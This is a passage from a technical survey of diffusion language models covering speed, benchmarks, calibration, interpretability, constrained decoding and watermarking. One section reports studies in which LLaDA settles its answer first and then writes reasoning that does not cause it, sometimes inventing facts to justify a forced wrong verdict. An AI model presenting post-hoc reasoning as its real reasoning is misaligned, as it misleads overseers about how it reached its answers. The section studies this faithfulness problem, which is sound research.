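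DiffusionGemma redraws every position at the next step, including those it kept. In one test, the team asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 first answered −1, then calculated −25 and had to correct itself. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25 as it developed the reasoning in the same block. It can't revise a block once it has moved on to the next.

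DiffusionGemma's state is partly continuous. Like Plaid, it uses self-conditioning with averaged embeddings, so in the toy example, some information about the 0.40 probability for "dog" would reach the next step even if the model had drawn "cat".

### The price of DiffusionGemma's speed

An autoregressive model serving one user spends most of its time moving weights from memory to the processor, which is often idle. DiffusionGemma uses that idle capacity. One of its steps handles 256 positions but takes only 3.2 times as long on the chip as generating a single token with Gemma 4. A block needs about 12 steps on average. At 19.74 tokens per step and 13.56 milliseconds each, this gives

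19.74 / 0.01356 ≈ 1,456 tokens per second

on one Nvidia H100, compared with 204 for Gemma 4. Gemma 4 reaches 303 when a small helper model drafts several tokens for it to check. The launch post, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag's *DiffusionGemma* (2026), advertised a more modest "up to 4x". The advantage also depends on how busy the chip is. From about 32 simultaneous requests, the autoregressive model produces more text in total.

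The table shows scores with reasoning switched on. The middle column comes from the same weights as the first, since DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time.

| Task | DiffusionGemma | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
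| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

DiffusionGemma scores almost the same as Gemma 4 on easy arithmetic but much lower on competition problems. Most of the drop on AIME disappears when the same weights generate one token at a time, so the conversion did not erase much of Gemma's mathematical ability. Parallel generation probably accounts for part of the difference, and shorter answers for another part. Across seven tests, DiffusionGemma generated about 4,000 tokens per answer in parallel and 5,200 one at a time, while Gemma 4 generated 7,200.

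The team also reports much higher scores for its model than for other open diffusion models, but these comparisons need care. In its tests, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, a 100-billion-parameter model, scored 80.0 on AIME but only 45.0 on GSM8K, a far easier maths test. The original 8-billion-parameter LLaDA had scored 78.6 on GSM8K after fine-tuning. The low score seems more likely to come from a fault in the test set-up than from weak arithmetic.

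### Mercury and Gemini Diffusion

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* calls Mercury, launched in 2025, the first commercial diffusion language model. Mercury 2 followed in February 2026. In September, Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described that version as the largest diffusion language model ever trained, to the company's knowledge. Mercury 3 came out on 19 October. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, writes 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two autoregressive models built for speed.

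Inception concludes that the scaling laws of autoregressive models "hold for diffusion too". Mercury's progress shows that a diffusion model can improve a great deal with size and still compete commercially. It is weaker evidence for a scaling law, because the announcement omits the compute and training data needed to test one, and it states the size only relative to Mercury 1.

The announcements of Mercury 2.5 and 3 don't specify whether the model starts from masks, random tokens or noisy vectors, or whether its denoiser outputs a softmax. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* names the type of corruption for LLaDA, DiffusionGemma and Nemotron, but gives only speed and quality for Mercury. Mercury may be discrete, because Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, co-wrote SEDD with two others, and researchers usually list Mercury alongside LLaDA.

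*ParallelBench* (2025), an outside benchmark, uses tasks in which words drawn at the same time can easily clash. An early version of Mercury reversed lists perfectly but had trouble with Latin squares, grids in which no symbol may repeat in a row or column. Most models that write one token at a time did better on Latin squares. These results would fit a model that draws several tokens independently, but both masked and uniform-state models do that. The testers also could not control how many tokens Mercury wrote at once, and could only assume that the service handled this internally.

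Google's Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, is also closed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* lists it with Mercury among the models "locked behind proprietary APIs", so customers can send requests but cannot download the weights. Gemini Diffusion and DiffusionGemma may well share a design, but the report does not specify whether Gemini Diffusion uses random tokens, as DiffusionGemma does.

### Who can read the probabilities?

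Anyone with suitable hardware can inspect the open models. Nie and colleagues released iLLaDA's weights and code, and Google released DiffusionGemma under a licence that allows almost any use, with code for two widely used software libraries. The code computes the softmax at every step, so a user can save it each time. For DiffusionGemma, that is 256 positions × 262,144 tokens, or about 67 million probabilities per step.

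Access to the weights also lets outsiders check a developer's description. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026), which builds a speech recogniser on DiffusionGemma, describes the same random starting tokens and lack of a mask symbol. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind changed the probabilities passed between steps to see which ones the model needed. Others can repeat such experiments with the released weights.

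Inception's announcement of Mercury 2.5 lists adjustable reasoning, parallel tool calls and output in a fixed data format, but does not mention token probabilities. Inception says Mercury 3 is compatible with OpenAI's interface, which has an option to return the log probability of each output token. This compatibility makes it easy to switch existing software to Mercury, but does not guarantee that Mercury supports every option.

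Even if a diffusion service returned the probability of each finished token, those probabilities could reveal very little. DiffusionGemma normally stops working on a block when its most probable tokens have stopped changing and the average entropy is 0.005 or less. If each position had only one rival token, that would correspond to a probability of about 0.9994 for the chosen token. In the arithmetic example, −25 would look almost certain, and a user would need the probabilities from earlier steps to see that −1 was more probable at first.

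## What do per-position probabilities reveal, and what do they leave hidden?

At every step of a masked model's generation, we can see which words are fixed, which positions are blank, and the probability of each vocabulary token at each blank. In the toy example "the □ □", the model gives probabilities of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for "the" as the middle word, and 0.60 for "sat" and 0.40 for "ran" as the last word. An autoregressive model at the same point would give probabilities only for the middle word.

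A model's confidence at a position is the highest probability it assigns to any token there (*CAI-DLLM*, 2026). Samplers use confidence to choose which blanks to fill, then discard the other probabilities. Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, argue that the discarded probabilities are useful, for example for detecting when a model's answer has settled.

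### Answers that settle early

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, ran LLaDA 8B on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. At each step they recorded the most probable token at every position, including the blanks, and noted when these tokens first matched the correct answer. In some runs they also placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the text to mark where the answer should go.

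| Order of filling | Correct answer on top by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident first | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, with "Answer:" | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The 97% quoted in the paper's abstract holds only for random filling, whereas LLaDA normally fills the most confident positions first. The confidence runs also worked through the text in blocks of 32 tokens, while the random runs treated all 256 positions as one block.

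Li and colleagues also counted only runs that ended with the correct answer, so we can't judge from the percentages how far to trust an answer that settles early. A wrong answer might settle just as early. Their speed-up method, Prophet, is a better test. Once the gap between the two highest logits in the answer region is large enough, it fills all remaining blanks at once. This cut the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4 with little loss of accuracy.

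Horvitz and colleagues fixed the answer's position in advance with a template that had blanks for the reasoning, then the words "The answer is:", then blanks for the answer. They measured the entropy of each answer blank and skipped the rest of the reasoning once the total fell below a threshold. On GSM8K, this made LLaDA 1.3 times faster and lowered its accuracy from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream, a masked model adapted from the autoregressive Qwen2.5, became only 1.1 times faster and lost 3.1 points of accuracy.

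The sum of the entropies is an upper limit on the uncertainty about the whole answer. In the earlier example of "New York" and "Los Angeles", each blank has two equally likely words and an entropy of 0.69, so the sum is 1.39. But there are only two possible cities, so the true uncertainty is 0.69. Overestimating the uncertainty is safe here, since it makes the model stop later than it could.

When the correct answer is known, as in training, the same probabilities can be used to grade unfinished reasoning. Horvitz and colleagues summed the log probabilities of the correct answer's tokens partway through generation. This score was a better predictor of whether the model would finish correctly than a separate 7-billion-parameter model built to grade reasoning steps.

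### Is a confident answer a correct one?

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 are right. Jiang and Park (2026) point out in *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* that calibration matters more than usual in a masked model, because confidence also determines which words the model fills in next. If the model is too confident in a wrong word, it puts that word into the text, and every later prediction builds on it.

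Confidence does fall as problems get harder. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaDA on 1,000 problems that required finding numbers hidden in a distracting passage and putting them into a formula. LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens fell from about 0.99 for simple sums to about 0.55 for the hardest formulas. But the paper mentions only one correct answer at the hardest level, so even 0.55 was probably far too high.

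LLaDA can assign high probabilities to the tokens of a wrong answer. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) gave it 400 GSM8K problems, first clean and then with some letters swapped. They measured confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, each taken when the model filled in that token. The typos cut accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. With typos, confidence was above 0.95 for 99.2% of LLaDA's wrong answers, compared with 2.2% for the autoregressive model LLaMA 3.

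Inflated confidence is easy to correct. Temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by a common rule, reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.133. But it can't change how answers rank by confidence. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Type | Clean problems | With typos |
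|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | masked | 0.664 | 0.575 |
| Dream 7B | masked | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | autoregressive | 0.741 | 0.628 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | autoregressive | 0.624 | 0.612 |

In Yadav and colleagues' figures, the gap between the two families' average ranking ability hardly changed, from 0.068 on clean problems to 0.063 on problems with typos. This doesn't support their conclusion that diffusion models lose more of their ranking ability to noise. The masked models ranked worst on the problems with typos, but with only two models of each type, this is weak evidence about masked diffusion in general.

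The paper explains the high confidence as a measure of how well an answer fits the rest of the text. If a typo changes the question, the model may solve the changed question consistently and give the result high probability. Generating more answers and comparing them is a much better check than reading the probabilities. When Yadav and colleagues had LLaDA produce ten more answers and measured their agreement, the ranking score rose from 0.575 to 0.842.

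Jiang and Park tried to improve the probabilities by running several copies of the model with slightly different weights and averaging their predictions. Their method then fills the positions where the averaged prediction has the lowest entropy. They report better calibration in code, mathematics, planning and molecule design, with accuracy mostly unchanged or higher. However, every step requires extra runs of the model.

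### Finding errors in the denoising history

A finished text shows only the last state, but the model computed an entropy for each blank at each step. Several groups have used this history to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. TraceDet, the first such detector, picks out a few informative steps. *DynHD* (2026) argues that this ignores the overall trend, and follows how the entropies change over the whole run. It also finds that most of the useful signal comes from a few tokens. *DeMTS* (2026) treats the grid of positions and steps as a set of parallel time series and adds information about the text's meaning.

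These detectors have to learn from labelled examples because no single entropy pattern means that a statement is false. *DynHD* reports that the range, trend and shape of the entropy curves vary a lot between questions. *TRE* (2026) warns that trained detectors may generalise poorly and that the extra networks they often need slow detection. It proposes a method that needs no training.

### Confidence depends on the order of filling

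Suppose again that cats only sit and dogs only run. The toy probabilities then correspond to three sentences: "the cat sat" with 0.50, "the dog ran" with 0.40 and the garbled "the the sat" with 0.10. If the model fills the middle word first, "cat" has a probability of 0.50. If it writes "sat" first, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Both values are correct given the words visible at the time, so low confidence may only mean that the model filled the word early.

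Filling in one word at a time gives "the cat sat" the same total probability in either order, since 0.50 × 1 and 0.60 × 0.83 are both 0.50. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that, with a perfect denoiser, sampling one word at a time in any order would follow the data distribution exactly. Real denoisers make errors, so the order affects the text they produce.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) studies this in the addition of long numbers. A model that first fills the positions where it is most confident writes digits that look easy from their own column before it has worked out the carries from other columns. In 148 + 352, the tens column alone gives 4 + 5 = 9, but the carry from 8 + 2 makes the correct digit 0. Some newer training methods focus on the positions a confidence-based sampler would choose, and *The Confidence Shortcut* argues that they reinforce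 the problem.

Choosing positions by confidence can fail in small models. When *DiLaDiff* tried this with a small MDLM, the model kept repeating tokens it predicted with high confidence, such as "the" and full stops. The paper notes that confidence is reliable for this purpose in larger models such as LLaDA.

### A probability for each word is not a probability for the text

A masked model draws the words within a step independently, so filling both toy blanks at once gives "the cat sat" a probability of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 instead of 0.50. *DUEL* (2026) concludes more generally that one trained network defines a different distribution over texts for each filling rule.

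A masked model has an exact likelihood, not only the usual bound, when the visible words fully determine which positions are filled next. Only one route then leads to a given text, and the text's probability is the product of the word probabilities along that route. With a random order, many routes lead to the same text, so their probabilities must be summed, and each route needs its own runs of the network. The usual bound assumes random filling, so for a model like LLaDA that chooses positions by confidence, it describes a different process from the one that produces the text.

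The missing exact value makes multiple-choice tests awkward. An autoregressive model can score a candidate answer in a single run by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens. A masked model usually has to mask the text at random many times and average the results. The number of repetitions varies widely:

- *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) uses 10.
- *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) uses 128.
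- *The Diffusion Duality, Chapter II* (2026) uses 1,024.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) found that accurate estimates need at least 256 repetitions, which it calls "unbearably slow". Rougher estimates can be good enough for some purposes. When *DiffScore* (2026) used the bound to rate summaries, 20 repetitions gave 96% of the agreement with human judges that 50 gave.

More repetitions reduce the random error but not the gap between the bound and the true value. Suppose answer A has a log probability of −10 and a bound of −12, while answer B has a log probability of −11 and a bound of −11.5. A is more probable, but a test that compares the bounds will choose B.

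Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In its basic form, training changes the model's weights in proportion to

reward × gradient of log p(answer)

which makes rewarded answers more probable and penalised ones less so. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues calls the missing log probability a significant barrier to using the methods that researchers developed for autoregressive models.

Many methods use a lower bound in place of an answer's true probability. This works for good answers, because raising the bound raises the minimum possible value of the true probability. It is less reliable for bad answers. *SPG* (2025) points out that training can lower the bound without lowering the true probability, so the model may not learn to avoid the answer. *GDSD* (2026) notes that the bound takes little compute, since as few as four maskings per answer can be enough, but reports that its bias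 can make training collapse.

Another option is to train on the series of choices the model made while writing an answer. The probability of that series can be computed exactly by multiplying the probabilities of each choice. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) argues that the product must include the choice of positions as well as words, and found that adding the positions greatly improved results. The per-position probabilities are therefore enough to reward or penalise a particular way of writing an answer, even when nobody can compute the probability of the answer itself.

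### Fixed words and random words

A plain masked model's output at visible positions is unreliable, so an observer of "the cat □" can look up the 0.50 probability that "cat" had when the model chose it, but can't find its current probability without masking the word again and rerunning the denoiser. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to judge finished texts based on the idea of having the model regenerate them.

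With a uniform-state model such as DiffusionGemma, a reader can see a word's probability rise or fall after the word appears. But without masks, "the dog ran" might be a nearly finished sentence or three random tokens. Telling them apart requires the denoiser's probabilities or the sampler's record of which tokens it kept. Few models have this problem so far. *Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) lists nine diffusion models in its comparison, and only Duo starts from random tokens.

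### Does the draft show how the model reasoned?

A plain masked model passes information from one step to the next only through the words it has filled in, so the partly filled text is a complete record of what is passed on. This is not true of a model with self-conditioning, such as DiffusionGemma. Even in a plain masked model, the text doesn't show how the network's many layers turn it into probabilities within each step.

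The finished text can also mislead readers about the order in which it was written. Horvitz and colleagues noticed that masked models often write a wrong answer first and then fill in reasoning to support it, even though the reasoning comes first on the page. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested LLaDA 8B on 1,069 GSM8K questions and found that it finalized its answer before at least half of the reasoning printed ahead of it in 15.9% of responses. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the figure to 24.5%.

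The figure was 73.9% on harder competition problems (MATH-500) with room for 512 tokens. Much of this was due to the limited space. With 256 or 512 tokens, LLaDA wrote most of its reasoning after the answer, but with 1,024 tokens the typical share fell to 2%. Dream wrote only about 2% of its reasoning after the answer even in short texts. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) likewise found that short texts and few steps make early answers more likely in multimodal diffusion models, which also take images as input. In one setting, more than 30% of answers appeared before the seventh step.

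Fixing the answer early can reduce accuracy. Yeom and colleagues turned 640 arithmetic problems into multiple-choice questions with a one-letter answer slot, and kept that slot blank until halfway through generation. As a control, they delayed a word of the reasoning instead. LLaDA answered 90.0% correctly when they delayed the answer and 87.5% when they delayed the other word. Dream's scores were 69.7% and 55.8%. The effect may be smaller in ordinary writing, where the models fix answers much later than they filled this reserved slot.

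Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested more directly whether the written reasons matter. LLaDA 8B had to judge 500 real-world claims, given the relevant evidence, and return a verdict with a short justification. It settled on the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then intervened in three ways:

1. **Delay the verdict.** When LLaDA had to write 90% of the justification first, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. It often had the right verdict early on and reversed it as the justification grew.
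2. **Force a wrong verdict.** LLaDA wrote a justification that contradicted the verdict in 44% of cases. In the other 56% it went along with the error, through faulty logic, invented facts or other failures.
3. **Supply the justification.** Given the flawed justifications from the second test, LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time. Given justifications written by people, it reached 97.1%.

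The last result shows that a justification affects LLaDA's verdict if it is already there when the model fills in the verdict. In normal generation it isn't, so the printed justification can't have produced the verdict and isn't the model's reason for it, however sensible it sounds.

Delaying the answer helped in arithmetic, probably because a sum depends on its intermediate results. It hurt in Devasier's fact-checking test, probably because the prompt already contained the evidence. The model could judge the claim directly, and a justification of about 48 tokens mostly gave it a chance to introduce mistakes. Devasier cautions that the result may not carry over to mathematics or to larger models.

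A masked model can fill in an answer after the working, even when the answer sits at the top of the text. Yu and colleagues prompted LLaDA to put the answer first. It filled in easy answers after about 10 of 256 steps but the hardest ones only after about 203, when most of the working was already there. When forced to write from left to right, the same model produced the hardest answers after 13 steps. A log of the steps can therefore show whether an answer was filled in before or after the working. Yeom and colleagues add that the log shows only when words became visible, not the order of the computations inside the network.

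### Reading the activations

To study those computations, researchers have to examine the network's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers, as they do with autoregressive models. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to LLaDA and Dream. Each autoencoder learns to rebuild activation vectors by combining a small number of directions from a set of about 16,000. These directions are called features, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept. To check this, *DLM-Scope* used one language model to describe what activates a feature and another to predict, from that description, which new texts would activate it.

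Separate autoencoders were trained on masked and visible positions. In some early layers, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's simplified version improved the model's predictions, even though that version contains less information. The active features also changed a lot at first and then stabilised when the model filled positions by confidence, but changed less when it filled them in random order.

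Adding a feature's direction to a model's activations tests whether the model uses that feature. Wang and colleagues did this at each of 30 denoising steps and scored the results for the intended concept and for fluency. In the deepest layer they tested, Dream scored 0.38 and Qwen2.5 scored −0.02. In a middle layer, Qwen2.5 did slightly better, scoring 0.14 to Dream's 0.11.

Activations also contain information about errors that the output probabilities miss. *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models* (Chiu and Liu, 2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of LLaDA and Dream to predict whether the finished output would be correct. On reasoning tasks, the classifiers' scores rose by 0.08 to 0.11 over the denoising steps, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their predictions at the first step mostly reflected how hard the prompt was.

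Yadav and colleagues trained a similar classifier on LLaDA's answers to the problems with typos. It scored 0.665 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, compared with 0.575 for the model's own confidence, so some of what the network had computed about its answer was missing from the probabilities. But the method helped on only five of eleven benchmarks, and it also raised LLaMA 3's score, from 0.628 to 0.721. Masked diffusion makes the unfinished text easier to read, but that text doesn't show this hidden information any more than an autoregressive model's output does.

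## Which kinds of control came back, and which were lost?

A masked diffusion model computes probabilities for the word at each blank, and developers can change them before the model samples a word. Developers have long controlled autoregressive models this way, and the same methods work on masked diffusion models, which can also fill gaps anywhere in a text. However, masked models have no direct equivalent of Diffusion-LM's steering, which uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the unfinished text.

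### Changing the probabilities at one position

In the toy example "the □ □", the denoiser gives the middle word a probability of 0.50 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.10 for "the". To ban a word, the sampler sets its logit to minus infinity before the softmax, a rule that *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states for autoregressive models. The banned word then has probability zero, and the softmax divides the others by their new total. After a ban on "cat", that total is 0.50:

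- dog: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80
- the: 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.20

The sampler can favour a word by adding a number to its logit. It also divides all the logits by the temperature, so lowering the temperature increases the differences between them. At temperature 0, the sampler always picks the most probable word.

| Change | cat | dog | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Ban "cat" | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
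| Add 1 to the logit of "dog" | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A masked model samples every token it adds, so banning a token at every masked position and every step keeps it out of the whole text. Words made of several tokens are harder to ban, because banning one of those tokens would also rule out other words that contain it.

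The ban also leaves the predictions for the other blanks unchanged within the same step. Suppose again that cats only sit and dogs only run. If the model fills both blanks at once after a ban on "cat", the last word is still "sat" with probability 0.60. The model writes "the dog sat" with probability 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, twice as often as without the ban. If it fills the middle blank with "dog" first, the denoiser can use that word to predict "ran".

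Fixing words in place is simpler in masked diffusion models than in any earlier kind of model. The user puts the words at the chosen positions and leaves blanks around them. MDLM and LLaDA never change visible tokens, so the words are certain to stay, whereas Plaid's token guidance could only make them more likely. Some autoregressive code models can also fill gaps, but they have trouble with several at once. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, removed random pieces from short C++ programs and had such models restore them. The share of programs completed by DeepSeek Coder 6.7B that had valid syntax fell from 93.9% with one gap to 32.9% with three.

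### Two allowed words can still clash

Other software often reads a model's output, such as a function call in the structured data format JSON, and one misplaced bracket can make that output useless. An autoregressive model's sampler can ban every token that would break the format, because all the earlier tokens are already known.

A masked model can draw several tokens in the same step, and whether one is valid can depend on the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so either character can be a decimal point, but ".." is not a number.

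Suppose the denoiser gives the first character a probability of 0.60 for the point and 0.40 for "1", and the second character 0.70 for the point and 0.30 for "1".

| Text | Probability if drawn independently | Probability among valid texts |
|---|---|---|
| .. | 0.42 | – |
| 1. | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| .1 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The most probable text is invalid. A sampler that went from left to right and banned invalid characters would choose the point first, because it has the higher probability, 0.60. It would then have to produce ".1", which is valid but less probable than "1.".

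Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, presented a method that finds the most probable valid text. It expresses the format as a finite automaton, a machine that reads one token at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. For these numbers, the states are "nothing yet", "digits only", "point only" and "digit and point". DINGO moves through the positions and remembers only the most probable way to reach each state:

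1. After the first character, "point only" has probability 0.60 and "digits only" has 0.40.
2. Two routes lead to "digit and point". A "1" after the point gives 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, and a point after the "1" gives 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. DINGO keeps the second.
3. "Digits only" now has probability 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. The best valid ending is therefore 0.28, and tracing it back gives "1.".

DINGO's computation grows linearly with the length of the text, even though the number of possible texts grows exponentially. The method treats a position that will stay masked for now as a stand-in for any token, so the unfinished text always has at least one valid continuation.

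Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on requests for JSON and on word problems whose answers are symbolic expressions. The middle column gives the results for a sampler that bans invalid tokens from left to right.

| Test | Model | Unconstrained | Left-to-right bans | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON in the requested format (%) | LLaDA 8B, chat | 87 | 78 | 100 |
| | Dream 7B, base | 15 | 23 | 100 |
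| | Dream 7B, chat | 85 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct expressions (%) | LLaDA 8B, chat | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| | Dream 7B, base | 17 | 21 | 23 |
| | Dream 7B, chat | 32 | 34 | 36 |

The JSON test checked only the format, which DINGO guarantees, so a score of 100 does not mean the contents were right. On the chat models, simple bans did worse than no constraint, probably because they often produced a valid beginning that never reached a valid end. The expressions are a better test of usefulness. On these, DINGO scored 4 to 13 points higher than unconstrained generation but only 2 to 5 points higher than simple bans. It added less than 0.2 seconds per answer.

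### Drawing from the valid texts

DINGO always returns the most probable text, so it allows no variety. Dang and Ermon draw from all valid texts in proportion to their probability, as in the last column of the number example. They also use these constrained probabilities to decide which position to fill first. Without the constraint, the model is most confident about the decimal point in second place (0.70), but with it, the most certain choice is "1" in first place (0.48 + 0.21 = 0.69).

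The table shows Dream's accuracy without and with the constraint.

| Task | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function calls in JSON | 63.9 → 71.5 | 22.3 → 69.0 |
| The same calls in Python format | 22.4 → 69.7 | 2.8 → 67.8 |
| Small Sudoku puzzles | 36.4 → 92.4 | 4.7 → 91.9 |
| Database queries | 52.7 → 53.0 | 15.5 → 52.1 |

The constraint helps most where the model gets the format wrong. Dream wrote a valid Python call only 36% of the time at temperature 0, and Dang and Ermon conclude that it often knew which function to call but not how to write the call. The constraint hardly improved Dream's database queries at temperature 0, so something other than format limited those. The collapse at temperature 1 is also partly specific to Dream, since LLaDA's unconstrained score on JSON calls fell only from 59.6 to 56.6.

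The Sudoku result is impressive because the automaton enforced only the grid format and the given numbers, not the rules of the puzzle. A perfect score on another puzzle, Countdown, is less impressive because that automaton accepted only correct arithmetic that reached the target number, which meant every output it accepted was a solution.

A straightforward version of the method more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the overhead to 4% by repeatedly splitting the text in half and processing the halves in parallel.

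### Exact steps can still distort the result

Even if every step samples exactly from the valid texts, the finished texts can have the wrong probabilities. *Twist, Don't Tilt* shows this with a three-letter text that must be any number of a's followed by at least one b. In the state "□ □ b", the denoiser gives a and b equal probability at each blank. The model fills the middle blank first. If it chooses b, the first letter can be a or b, but if it chooses a, the first letter must be a. The constrained step therefore chooses a for the middle with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33.

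Suppose that once a is in the middle, the denoiser raises the probability of a in first place from 0.5 to 0.9. The constrained step was then based on too low a probability that texts with a in the middle would end up valid, and their correct share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 0.47. The proposed remedy, TWISTER, writes several copies of the text in parallel, weights each one to account for such changes (here by 0.9 / 0.5) and resamples the copies by weight. Bans can also distort an autoregressive model's output, so this problem is not a reason to prefer either family.

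### Grammars for program code

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it cannot check brackets nested to any depth. Programming languages need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can contain one another. Mündler and colleagues built the first method that enforces such grammars on diffusion models. It checks whether each change the model proposes still leaves a way to finish:

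1. Treat every run of blanks as a gap that can hold any amount of text. A partial program might be "int □ { □ 2; }".
2. Build a finite automaton that accepts every possible way of filling the gaps.
3. Combine it with the grammar and search for a text that satisfies both. Here "int main() {return 2;}" does, so the method accepts the change.
4. If no such text exists, reject the change and let the model draw again. After 100 failures, stop asking the model and use a valid text from the search.

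The last step has a large effect on LLaDA's results:

| Task | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Valid, with forced endings | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, with forced endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ programs | 13.3% | 36.1% | 99.7% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| JSON | 77.6% | 88.8% | 100% | 43.1% | 49.3% |
| Chemical formulas | 58.2% | 91.3% | 100% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Nearly all the C++ programs ended up valid, but only about one in twenty passed its tests. Most of the gain in validity came from forced endings, which are chosen to fit the grammar without regard to the task. Describing the grammar in the prompt instead was unreliable. It raised LLaDA's share of correct JSON answers to 50.1% but halved its share of valid C++ programs.

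Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-then-Verify*, found a flaw in the first step. Suppose a C++ program contains "for ( □ □" and the model proposes a closing bracket for the second blank. A "for" loop needs two semicolons between its brackets, and the remaining blank will normally hold only one. Mündler and colleagues' method accepts the bracket anyway, because it assumes that the gap before the bracket can grow.

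Zhang and colleagues keep the real number of blanks. They sample several fillings for the blanks before the last visible token from the denoiser's probabilities, and accept the new token if a parser finds that at least one result can still become a valid program. In a test on partial programs known to be completable, ten attempts found a valid filling 98.1% of the time for Dream and 97.3% for LLaDA, so the method occasionally rejects a good token.

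### Watermarks without a fixed previous word

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's text. In the common red-green scheme, a secret key and the previous token determine which part of the vocabulary, often a quarter, is "green". The sampler adds a constant to the logits of the green tokens. The detector recomputes which tokens were green and tests whether the text contains more of them than expected by chance.

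A masked model may choose a token while the one before it is still masked. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) first tried watermarking only tokens whose previous token was already visible. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 63% of LLaDA's watermarked texts and 49% of Dream's.

Their solution uses the denoiser's probabilities for the missing token. Suppose the constant is 4, and "sat" is green after "cat" and "the" but red after "dog". With the toy probabilities for the middle word, the sampler adds

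4 × (0.50 + 0.10) = 2.4

to the logit of "sat". A second bonus favours words that would make the likely next word green. The detector works as before, and it now found 99% of the texts from both models, which averaged 275 tokens for LLaDA and 213 for Dream.

The watermark measurably reduced quality, though Gloaguen and colleagues call the effect minimal. The perplexity of LLaDA's text, as scored by another model, rose by about 40%, and LLaDA's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 59.4% to 56.0%. The watermark survived changes to up to 30% of the words. Paraphrasing weakened it, though longer texts made up for some of the loss. *TIDEmark* (Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter, 2026) chooses the marks for a whole block of tokens together, which makes detection easier without distorting the text more.

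### Why a classifier cannot nudge a token

Diffusion-LM could move a vector slightly closer to "cat", but a masked-token model changes a mask into a word in a single step. *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models* (2024) explains that the gradients used to guide continuous models are not defined for discrete states.

Schiff, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models*, returned to Bayes' rule. They put each candidate word into the text, ask a classifier how well the result meets the requirement, and multiply the word's probability by the answer. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for the other two words:

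- cat: 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45
- dog: 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.04
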